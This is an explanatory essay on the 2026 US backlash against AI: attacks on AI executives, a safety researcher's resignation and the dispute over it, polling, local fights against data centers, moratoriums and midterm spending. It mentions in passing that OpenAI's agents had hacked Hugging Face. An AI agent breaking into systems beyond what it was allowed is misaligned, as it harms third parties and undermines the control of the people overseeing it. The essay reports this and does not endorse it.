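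In April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had recently approved a data center, and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". That month a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and within four days two other people shot at Altman's door. According to Jasmine Sun's *AI populism's warning shots*, neither attack on Altman's home injured anyone.

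Of the three attacks, only the firebombing has a known connection to the fear of extinction. The suspect, a 20-year-old, had written about existential risk and accused AI executives of "gambling with your future and the lives of your children". The two people suspected of shooting at Altman's door were 23 and 25, and Sun knew little else about them. The note at Gibson's house was about data centers, and a local dispute over a building seems to explain the shots fired there.

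Safety advocates rejected the violence. Stop AI had reported its own founder, and PauseAI and some of Altman's harshest critics condemned the attack on his home. Sun noticed that some people on Instagram reacted differently. She expects many disillusioned young people to see AI executives as justified targets, as some saw the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, whom a gunman killed in 2024. People who approve of such attacks needn't have heard of AI safety, since there are many other reasons to hate a technology billionaire.

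Sun doesn't blame warnings about AI for the attacks, but she calls violence an "expected consequence" of the more inflammatory ones. This is hard to test because millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone, and one of them is suspected of throwing a firebomb. Still, someone who believes a company may soon kill everybody can more easily find an excuse for violence than someone annoyed by AI pictures, so safety groups have a particular duty to reject violence.

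### How violence affects a movement's moderates

The radical flank effect is the help or damage that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderates. The extreme wing might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous.

Experiments have found that extreme tactics can increase support for moderate groups but reduce support for the movement that uses them. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. Participants supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a radical group in the same movement, even though the description of the moderates stayed the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, caused this effect, and radical demands did not. But *The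 Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics itself.

Outside the laboratory, Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's orbital motorway, in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The increase was small, and other news that week could have contributed to it.

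For AI, these studies suggest that attacks will hurt the groups people connect with the attackers and may help the groups they don't. An organization that lobbies for audits could benefit because audits seem moderate compared with firebombing. PauseAI is in a worse position because the suspect had posted in its online chat. However, participants in the experiments read about two clearly separate groups, while the industry's supporters have an incentive to describe safety advocates and attackers as one movement. The British study is probably a better guide to Stop AI's blockades, which resemble Just Stop Oil's tactics, than to gunfire.

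Nobody seems to have surveyed support for safety groups before and after the April attacks. Worry about AI itself didn't noticeably decline, since Pew's June figure was about the same as in earlier years.

### "Anti-tech extremism"

Officials and researchers have begun to call this kind of hostility "anti-tech extremism." In an essay for ZNetwork, Velislava Hillman and Nick Couldry mention internal bulletins in which US intelligence officials warn about "anti-tech violent extremist activity" and list "environmental extremists" among the possible threats to data centers. Some experts who use the term also blame the industry. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argues that people can become desperate when they hear AI described as both disruptive and inevitable.

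Hillman and Couldry, who both study technology's effects on society, object that the label covers people with almost nothing in common, such as a teacher who doubts that chatbots help students learn and a novelist suing over copyright. They argue that once officials group such people together, the question changes from whether a complaint is valid to whether the person making it is dangerous. They compare the label to "anti-communism" during the Cold War, which people used to discredit antiwar activists who had never belonged to a communist party. As an example of how far AI's supporters will go, they cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down was "a form of murder" because of the lives AI could save.

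The bulletins do refer to violence in the passages Hillman and Couldry quote, and the police had good reason to investigate after the shots at Gibson's house. A term limited to people who commit such attacks wouldn't threaten a teacher or a novelist. But a category that already includes "environmental extremists" is easy to stretch, and it could come to include a safety advocate who says that AI companies endanger everyone's lives.

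### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly: "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

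The thread spread much further than earlier warnings of this kind. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Associated Press, 2026) put its audience at 100 million people after two days. By September 13 it had 169 million views, 28 times as many as the announcement of Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). X counts repeat views by the same person, so fewer than 169 million people must have seen it.

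Researchers had quit over safety before without causing much of a stir. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares their warnings to matches struck on damp ground. But by September, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, an OpenAI model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, and people outside the industry were starting to think they should pay attention. It also helped that *The Wall Street Journal* had arranged an exclusive story with Coxon, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns of catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

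Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

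Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, then said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." On Saturday, September 12, he called for AI companies to slow down, and fellow chief executives Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed him. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies had endorsed a similar idea in July, but most of the public had not heard it from chief executives before. Amodei's plan still involved building more powerful models. As paddo pointed out, he and Coxon agreed about the facts but disagreed about what to do.

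### How much more worried people became

Many Americans believed AI might destroy humanity long before they heard of Coxon. In an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, 53% said this was somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same survey, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 voters in May and June 2026 and found a much lower share, 27%, who considered extinction likely. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled considered extinction likely but didn't rank AI that high.

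Days after the resignation, a Politico poll of 2,064 adults found that 63% saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. This included 17% who called it almost certain, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A person who sees a "moderate risk" of something may not think it likely, so this 63% isn't comparable with The Argument's 27% and doesn't show that fear more than doubled over the summer.

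Questions that pollsters had asked before are a better guide. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period.

| Opinion | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
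| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

Reuters correctly called its result a new high, but its series had begun only in March. The September poll had a three-point margin of error. If August's sample was about as large, the margin for the difference between the two polls would be about four points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac's figure fell slightly. Liberals clearly became more worried, but that change was measured over three years, and much of it could have come before Coxon quit.

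The salience of AI did rise sharply. In polling by Blue Rose Research, AI's importance to the public rose more in one week of September than over the whole previous year, even though the firm had found in January that no issue was rising faster. In the Reuters poll, 69% of people said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. Most of them had probably started to think about AI more often without changing their minds about it.

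Coxon can't be credited with all of this. Within a week of his thread, people also heard from Kokotajlo, Hubinger, three chief executives and the president, and no poll separates their effects.

### A cult, a left-wing front or a paid operation

Skeptics responded quickly. On September 10 the conservative website Townhall published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), whose full headline described the story as "a lot more complicated". Researcher Parker Thayer, who had looked at which accounts shared Coxon's posts in the first few minutes, called the thread the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI "into oblivion". *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports that Thayer found it suspicious that Coxon came forward so soon before Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence.

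Musk replied to Thayer that someone had been preparing "this psy op (for lack of a better term)" for a long time. Within days he supported Amodei's call for a slowdown.

In Ireland on September 13, President Trump called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026). The next day he published six posts on Truth Social. He called himself the "Hoax Buster" and wrote that the hoax was "That AI is going to take over, consume, and destroy the World". He compared it to warnings about climate change and to the investigation of his first campaign's links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (RTL Today, *'I am the hoax buster'*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson supported him.

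Trump also described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and called its members "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". A homeowner who objects to a noisy data center and a scientist who fears superintelligence would both fit this description. Hillman and Couldry had warned of this kind of grouping, though they were writing about security officials.

The charges against safety advocates don't fit together well. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Other critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules because only rich companies could afford to follow them. The same rules can't both bankrupt these companies and give them an advantage. It is also hard to see safety advocates as a left-wing front when some of the industry's fiercest critics on the left treat talk of extinction as advertising.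 And if anyone meant the warnings to excite investors, it didn't work, because AI stocks fell that week.

Some criticism was more careful. Lambert, who thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, accepts that Coxon was sincere. But he says his friends elsewhere in the field agree that people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts. He also disputes a central step in Coxon's warning, that AI will speed up AI research until nobody can monitor it. Lambert expects human decisions, limited computing power and the models' poor intuition to slow this down. People who call safety advocates a cult make a similar complaint about the advocates' fervor, but they don't usually offer an alternative forecast.

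### Johnston's analysis of the backlash

Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was behind these attacks. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns to hold AI companies accountable, so he is not a neutral investigator. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts that had promoted the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticized METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary.

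People had made versions of all these arguments before, but each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. They included Leading the Future, the super PAC network; Innovation Council Action, another political group with industry ties; Alliance for the Future, which doesn't disclose its donors; and Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that pays for some of this advocacy. The White House also shared a Pentagon account's statement that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

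Johnston concludes that critics of safety advocates are running the same kind of campaign they accuse the advocates of running. He shows fairly convincingly that people with money at stake helped spread the attacks, but he has less evidence that they coordinated. People with the same interests often react to the same news on the same day without consulting each other, and safety advocates must have posted more about Coxon that week too. Johnston also chose the accounts because they had promoted the backlash. To judge whether the industry drove it, he would have to compare how many readers those accounts reached with how many saw similar posts from people with no ties to the industry.

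There were such people. Johnston himself names Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, commentators with no known links to AI companies, and Jim Stewartson, who is on the left and dismisses safety fears as industry hype.

### The money and publicists behind the warnings

Thayer had used much the same method as Johnston to reach the opposite conclusion. He looked into the funders of those who had shared Coxon's posts and found two networks: Dustin Moskovitz's Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets some of its money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Both men have also invested in Anthropic.

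Many well-funded groups are trying to spread warnings about AI, as Johnston acknowledges. Anyone who distrusts Andreessen Horowitz's political spending has reason to ask about Moskovitz's too. But the people Thayer found were already worried about extinction, so they would probably have shared Coxon's posts no matter who paid their salaries. Spreading the posts would also be an odd way for investors to protect Anthropic, since Coxon accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

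On September 24 the technology publication Pirate Wires added a more specific charge, citing sources who said that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews. Coxon had insisted that he wasn't working with any outside organization. One source said the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in advance to coincide with Coxon's announcement. A post by SmokingJoe (2026), *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, brought the report to the conservative forum Free Republic.

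If the unnamed sources are right, Coxon misled people about who was helping him. That matters because he was asking the public to trust his account of two secretive companies. Part of this may have an innocent explanation, since someone who suddenly receives hundreds of interview requests might hire a publicist after telling reporters he has none. The bookings for Soares are harder to explain that way, because they would mean the firm knew what was coming.

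Lambert had guessed as much two weeks earlier. He suspected that Coxon had told safety groups of his plan, perhaps that same morning, and asked them to spread his posts. Lambert called this "opportunistic media coordination" and normal practice, and didn't think it amounted to a mass political campaign. He thought nobody involved had expected the posts to spread so far. Coxon seems to have lost money by leaving. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had quit two months before his stock options were due to vest.

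Each side has accused the other of astroturfing, and neither has quite proved it. Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz posted under their own names, so readers could tell who was speaking. Alliance for the Future's secret donors come closer to astroturfing, as does Coxon's use of an undisclosed publicist while saying he was acting alone. But a publicist who can get Coxon onto television can't necessarily produce 169 million views, and more than half of Americans had told YouGov that AI might destroy humanity a year before anyone booked his interviews. Leicht had predicted that opponents would accuse safety advocates of astroturfing, and Coxon's apparent secrecy made that easier.

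### Did the attacks change public opinion?

Most people didn't accept the president's account of AI as a hoax. Politico's pollster, the British company Public First (unrelated to the American campaign network of the same name), interviewed people from September 13 to 15, while Trump was posting. About half thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction really believed it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Even among 2024 Trump voters, 60% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris voters. Many of them had probably not read his posts when they were interviewed.

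Three weeks later, on October 8, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher and one of those who disapproved, complained that he would let the companies "do whatever they want". The 67% must include some people who disapprove of everything Trump does, but it is not evidence that his attack on safety advocates was popular.

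The campaign may still have affected conservatives. The share of them who worry about AI ending humanity was almost the same in September 2026 as in 2023, while the liberal share had risen by 19 points. Perhaps the campaign stopped conservatives from becoming more worried after Coxon's warning. But Pew's surveys show that Democrats had become more concerned about AI than Republicans by June, three months before the campaign began, so the two groups may already have been moving apart. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would need to have asked the same conservatives the same question in early September and again in October.

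The industry doesn't need to persuade voters if it can persuade politicians, and Johnston thinks the campaign is succeeding with politicians. Vance and Johnson repeated its message. But in December 2025, long before Coxon resigned, Trump had ordered his administration to sue states over their AI laws, so he didn't need posts about effective altruists to turn him against regulation. He may have encouraged the campaign more than it influenced him.

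Competition with China seems to be a stronger argument for his side than the claim of a hoax. Trump posted that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way, without saying where. The day before, China's minister of state security had warned that AI endangered his country's security. Still, the fear of falling behind influences people who take the danger seriously. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that the same Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility of destruction found Americans split on whether to slow down and risk losing the lead. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead, and some of them evidently want the United States to build AI first even though they believe it could destroy humanity.

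## How local opposition to data centers became AI policy

People who disagree about China or the risk of human extinction can still agree that they don't want a data center near their homes. Since the start of 2025, residents have helped stop dozens of projects across the United States, mostly by arguing about water, electricity and farmland. Politicians have since turned these arguments into state and national proposals, which some present as ways to control AI.

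### Howell Township

In 2025, Stantec Consulting Michigan and Randee LLC asked Howell Township, a southern Michigan community of about 8,000 people, to rezone 1,077 acres, most of it farmland, for a $1 billion data center. Randee promised 1,000 temporary construction jobs and more tax revenue than many of the county's largest taxpayers paid combined, according to Planet Detroit (2025). Township officials expected $20 million to $30 million a year, as ClickOnDetroit's *Developer pulls rezoning request for proposed AI data center in Howell Township* (2025) reports. Residents didn't know which technology company was behind the plan.

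Hundreds of people came to a Howell Township planning commission meeting on September 23, Understanding AI reports, though such meetings usually drew about three. More than a hundred spoke against the proposed data center, and the meeting went on past 2 a.m. Dan Bonello, an organizer, said the opponents ranged from "goth people" to "grandmas with walkers". Almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water, but local radio station WHMI's *'The Fight's Not Over': Data Center Rejected by Howell Twp. Planning Commission* described secrecy about the company as by far the biggest concern. Some also asked whether homes or the data center would get power first in an outage. The commission voted unanimously against the rezoning.

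That vote was only advice to the township board, which had the final say. According to ClickOnDetroit's *Livingston County planning commission rejects farmland rezoning for AI data center* (2025), the developers offered in November to pay for infrastructure, accept limits on noise and light, and use "dry cooling", which needs less water. The county's planners still voted unanimously against the rezoning. By then residents had learned that the company was Meta.

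An estimated 800 people came to the Howell Township board's meeting on November 20, and almost 60 spoke. The board unanimously passed a six-month moratorium on data centers, but it didn't cover the rezoning request, which the board would still decide in December (Mathews, 2025, *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*). Trustee Tim Boal moved to freeze the rezoning too, but no other member supported him. Trustee Shane Fagan said he was not a "no data center advocate" and thought the farming families should be able to sell to whomever they wanted.

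Opponents were angry that the Howell Township board could waive its six-month moratorium for any applicant, and that township officials had signed non-disclosure agreements about the project. They threatened to collect the 900 signatures needed for a referendum, according to The Livingston Post's *Howell Township board passes six-month moratorium, but not what opponents wanted* (2025).

The board never had to vote on the rezoning, because the developers withdrew their request the day before the December meeting. Construction Review Online (2025) reported that the developers said this was the right way to honor the moratorium. They may also have wanted to avoid a refusal, which would have made them wait a year before reapplying. Breanne Green, one of the organizers, called the withdrawal "temporary relief".

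Residents were still involved a year later, in November 2026, when the township's latest six-month moratorium was about to expire and the planning commission was considering permanent rules for data centers. Trustees had also asked their attorney to draft a ban on non-disclosure agreements, according to WHMI's *Howell Twp Considers Ban on NDAs*.

Opponents in Saline Township, also in Michigan, did everything Howell's opponents did but still lost. The township's board refused to rezone 575 acres for a data center, and the landowners and a company tied to the developer sued. They argued that the township was excluding a lawful use of land, which the state constitution forbids. Fortune (2026) reported in May that construction of the $16 billion project began within weeks of the refusal.

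### How many projects opponents have stopped

Heatmap, an energy and climate publication, counted at least 25 data center projects that developers canceled after local opposition in 2025, up from six in 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Fortune reported more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026. Developers were also proposing more projects, which explains part of the increase. As of January 2026, Heatmap had recorded opposition to 99 of 770 planned data centers, Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up': Rising Backlash Forces Data Center Developers To Rethink Community Strategy* reports. Developers canceled roughly 40% of the projects that faced sustained opposition.

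Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) put the value of projects canceled that year by October at more than five times the 2025 figure of about $50 billion. Both figures count planned projects, some of which developers might never have built anyway.

Other researchers count different things, so it isn't clear whether opponents are stopping more projects each quarter. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts projects that opponents delayed as well as those they blocked, and lists 75 in the first quarter, worth about $130 billion. The same group counted 45 in the second quarter, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). But Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports that a third tracker, Relae, found that cancellations doubled to 16 in the third quarter.

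Opposition is common even where nobody has proposed a data center. In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans whether they would favor an AI data center in their area. About 70% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 7% were strongly in favor (Jones 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In NBC's poll that month, only 22% of voters felt very negative about AI itself. Many people evidently feel more strongly about a data center near their home than about AI, which gives local politicians good reason to pay attention.

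Other pollsters found smaller majorities opposed. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put opposition at 61% in June and July, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* found 65% in a survey of about 3,200 adults. Gallup didn't offer a neutral answer, so some people without a firm view may have chosen a side.

### Which complaints are justified

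Water is the reason opponents give most often in press reports, but nationally it is the weakest. Understanding AI calls the problem greatly exaggerated, because factories, farms and leisure use far more. A single large data center can still strain a small community's water supply. *Ordinance #26-01 of 2026* (2026), from Almira Township, another Michigan township, states that a very large data center can use up to five million gallons a day, as much as 50,000 people. It adds that the township's residents depend entirely on groundwater. In Howell Township, a data center using that much would need about six times as much water as all the residents. But five million gallons is an upper limit, and dry cooling would greatly reduce water use. Local officials need to ask what cooling system a developer plans to use and how much water the local source can supply.

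The complaint about electricity prices is better supported by evidence. Data centers use a lot of power, and utilities sometimes charge all their customers for the new equipment this requires. In June, Fortune (2026) cited studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover the cost of delivering power. If wholesale power makes up half of a $150 monthly bill, the customer would pay between $4.50 and about $22 more. Microsoft and other companies have pledged not to pass on these increases, though many voters don't believe them.

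The cost of supplying electricity to a data center can spread across a whole region. A township that rejects a data center avoids the noise and keeps its farmland, but its residents may still pay higher electric bills if the developer builds in the next county. Higher bills are therefore a better reason for state rules than for a local ban.

Noise is a real but very local problem. Cooling equipment and backup generators are loud, and how much they disturb people depends on the design and the distance to the nearest house. A township can set noise limits before it approves a building, and the Howell developers had agreed to some.

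The Howell project would also have taken up about 1.7 square miles of land. Whether that is a harm depends on who is judging. Neighbors valued the open fields, but the family that owned them wanted to sell.

Howell's residents were right about the secrecy. Local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements, and the planning commission voted before the public knew that Meta was involved. A company may have an ordinary reason for secrecy, such as keeping landowners from raising their prices, but residents can't easily judge a promise about water or noise if they don't know who is making it. How common such agreements are nationally is less clear.

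None of these complaints is about what AI systems can do. Activists against data centers sometimes talk about where AI is heading, according to Understanding AI, but reports of the Howell meetings mention neither chatbots nor superintelligence.

### From zoning boards to Albany and Washington

In June, New York Governor Kathy Hochul wouldn't say whether she would sign a data center moratorium. On July 14, 2026, she ordered one herself, the first statewide data center moratorium in the country (Brown, 2026, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*). The legislature had already passed a bill with a one-year moratorium, but Hochul chose to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

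The New York governor's order blocks new large data centers for up to a year while state officials write guidelines to protect residents and the environment. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the value of the halted development at $10 billion. Unless the state extends the pause, it will end by July 2027.

Hochul gave much the same reasons as the residents of Howell. She said progress shouldn't come with "a higher utility bill, deleted water supply, or noise pollution" (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). A company could meet all of these concerns with a quiet, efficient building and still train any model it wanted there.

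By March 2026, legislators in 12 states had proposed temporary bans on data centers. Maine's legislature passed one that spring that would pause data centers needing 20 megawatts or more until 2027, but it wasn't in force when Hochul signed her order. In September, Heatmap News' *These 5 States Are Primed for a Data Center Pause* (2026) listed Arizona, Kansas, New Hampshire, Ohio and Oklahoma as states where a pause might come next.

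The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill has a different purpose. It would halt data center construction and upgrades nationwide until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. The ban would continue until that legislation "expressly terminates" it, according to a clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. AI companies that wanted to build again would have a reason to help pass a law they might otherwise fight.

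The clause can't stop a later Congress from repealing the moratorium and replacing it with weak rules, or with none. The bill is also very unlikely to pass. Both chambers now have a version, but one forecaster with a strong record put its chance of passing at "less than zero", according to Understanding AI. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

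### The ballot measures of November 2026

Local voters could act without waiting for Congress. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that they sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local contests on November 3. They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full and 12 partial bans. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and some other developments.

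Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, as Trapnell (2026) reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. That limit allows small data centers but keeps out the largest AI projects. OpenAI has announced a data center in the United Arab Emirates that would use a gigawatt, 40 times the limit. Some of the seven measures in Illinois were only advisory, so officials can ignore the results.

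The 40 victories probably exaggerate how one-sided national opinion is, because a town is more likely to vote on data centers if many of its residents are already angry about one. But opposition in Ohio extends well beyond the towns that voted. In a Bowling Green State University poll the month before, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data center construction.

### Do building limits make AI safer?

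Some AI safety advocates are glad to have data center opponents as allies. At the March protest in San Francisco, the organizer Michaël Trazzi and others were excited to "have Bernie on our side". Training advanced models takes enormous amounts of computing power, so if companies can't build enough data centers, their models may improve more slowly, and researchers and governments would have more time to prepare.

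Local opposition has probably delayed the growth of computing power only slightly so far. The projects that opponents stopped in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF analysts expect American data centers to need by 2035. Even a larger loss wouldn't delay a fast-growing industry for long. If a company planned to double its computing power every year, and local opposition left it with a tenth less than it planned, it would reach any given level only about eight weeks late. Opponents would have to block half of the planned computing power to delay the company by a year.

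A company short of computing power can also choose what to cut back. It might limit how much customers use its chatbots and keep training its next model. The public would then notice the shortage before safety researchers gained any time.

Developers can also build elsewhere. Understanding AI reports that one developer withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one in Stokes County, about a hundred miles north. Vasundhara Kaul of Purdue University has found more data centers in counties with larger non-white populations, even after accounting for land, population and state tax policy. Kaul and a co-author, Daniel Schiff, told Grossmann (2026) in *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* that they think better regulation is possible, but warned that powerful people tend to push harms onto those who can't object. If residents of richer places get better at stopping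 data centers, poorer places may get more of them, and total computing power might hardly change.

Building data centers abroad would be worse for safety than building them in the next county. American officials can inspect a data center in Ohio, and Congress could give them the power to shut it down, but they would have much less control over one in the Gulf. MIRI's proposed "off switch" depends on governments being able to reach the computers, so a moratorium that sent the computers overseas could make a later halt harder. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to prevent this with export restrictions, but the local bans and New York's order have no such protection.

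Nora Belrose objected that a pause on training would move work elsewhere and that progress would jump afterward. Both objections also apply to a data center moratorium. Developers could spend a one-year moratorium buying equipment and designing buildings, then start construction on all of them at once. Some safety advocates think complaints about data centers' water use are greatly exaggerated. If they campaign beside people who rely on those complaints, they risk losing the trust of experts who know the figures.

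The leverage argument is stronger than the delay argument because companies will make concessions to get a building approved. In Howell, the developers offered different cooling, money for infrastructure and limits on noise. But those concessions addressed what residents had asked for, and a township board isn't in a position to demand safety tests of Meta's models. Only a state or national government could trade approval for AI safety measures. The Sanders bill is designed to do this, whereas Hochul's order covers only protections for residents and the environment.

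Local campaigners may also lose interest once a project leaves. Understanding AI cites the *Wired* reporter Paresh Dave, who noticed that many factories making servers and electrical gear for data centers face almost no opposition. Howell's residents kept attending meetings for a year after they won, but they worked on zoning and non-disclosure agreements in their own township.

The Annenberg surveys also suggest that anger about data centers doesn't automatically become support for regulating AI. Opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in four months, while the share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. That share was already high and four months is a short time, but it should have risen at least a little if anger about data centers were quickly turning into support for regulating AI.

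## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, 2026. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reports that anger about data centers helped them win.

An opinion puts pressure on candidates when they expect to lose votes over it. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, took this as a sign of public resistance but hadn't seen either governor's polling. Shapiro won and Abbott lost. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken a hard line on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows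 tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

Donors can push candidates the other way. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that raised a huge sum, used it to punish politicians who opposed the rules its donors wanted, and supported allies in both parties. A legislator who has watched a colleague lose after such a campaign may drop a bill before anyone spends money to oppose it.

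### Who spent money on AI

Leading the Future opposes strict regulation and wants federal law to override state AI laws. Gage reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. In the general election, the network mostly supported candidates in safe seats. It also backed three Republicans in competitive races, all of whom lost: Darline Graham, running for the Senate in South Carolina, and the House candidates Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. A smaller pro-AI group, Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million on four Republican Senate candidates, who also lost.

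Supporting safe candidates makes a group look more successful than it is. Fairshake claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. But *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were already favored and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A donor to a safe candidate may gain a grateful member of Congress, but the victory doesn't show that the money won any votes.

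Public First campaigns for safety rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Sledge reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. Public First's super PACs have other donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and some Anthropic researchers.

Public First supported candidates from both parties because it wanted both to take responsibility for AI safety. Gage names four Democrats it supported at some stage of the campaign, all of whom won in November. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. Public First will therefore have far more Democratic than Republican allies among the new members of Congress. Safety advocates who fear a partisan split over AI had hoped to avoid this imbalance.

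Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together attack candidates with ties to AI money. Guardrails Alliance gets its funds from AI company employees and two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. In October it began a campaign against candidates of both parties in competitive districts, as Curi (2026) reported in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Tomorrow Together's leaders are Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy. Gage credits the two groups with 11 defeats in 11 attempts, but this counts Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, twice because both groups opposed him. Nine of the ten candidates they defeated were Republicans.

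Together, the safety and populist super PACs reported spending $44.4 million for or against candidates, compared with $27.9 million from the industry's side. Alex McCoy of Humans First had assumed that safety advocates couldn't match the industry's money, and grassroots groups like PauseAI certainly can't.

### Why the totals differ

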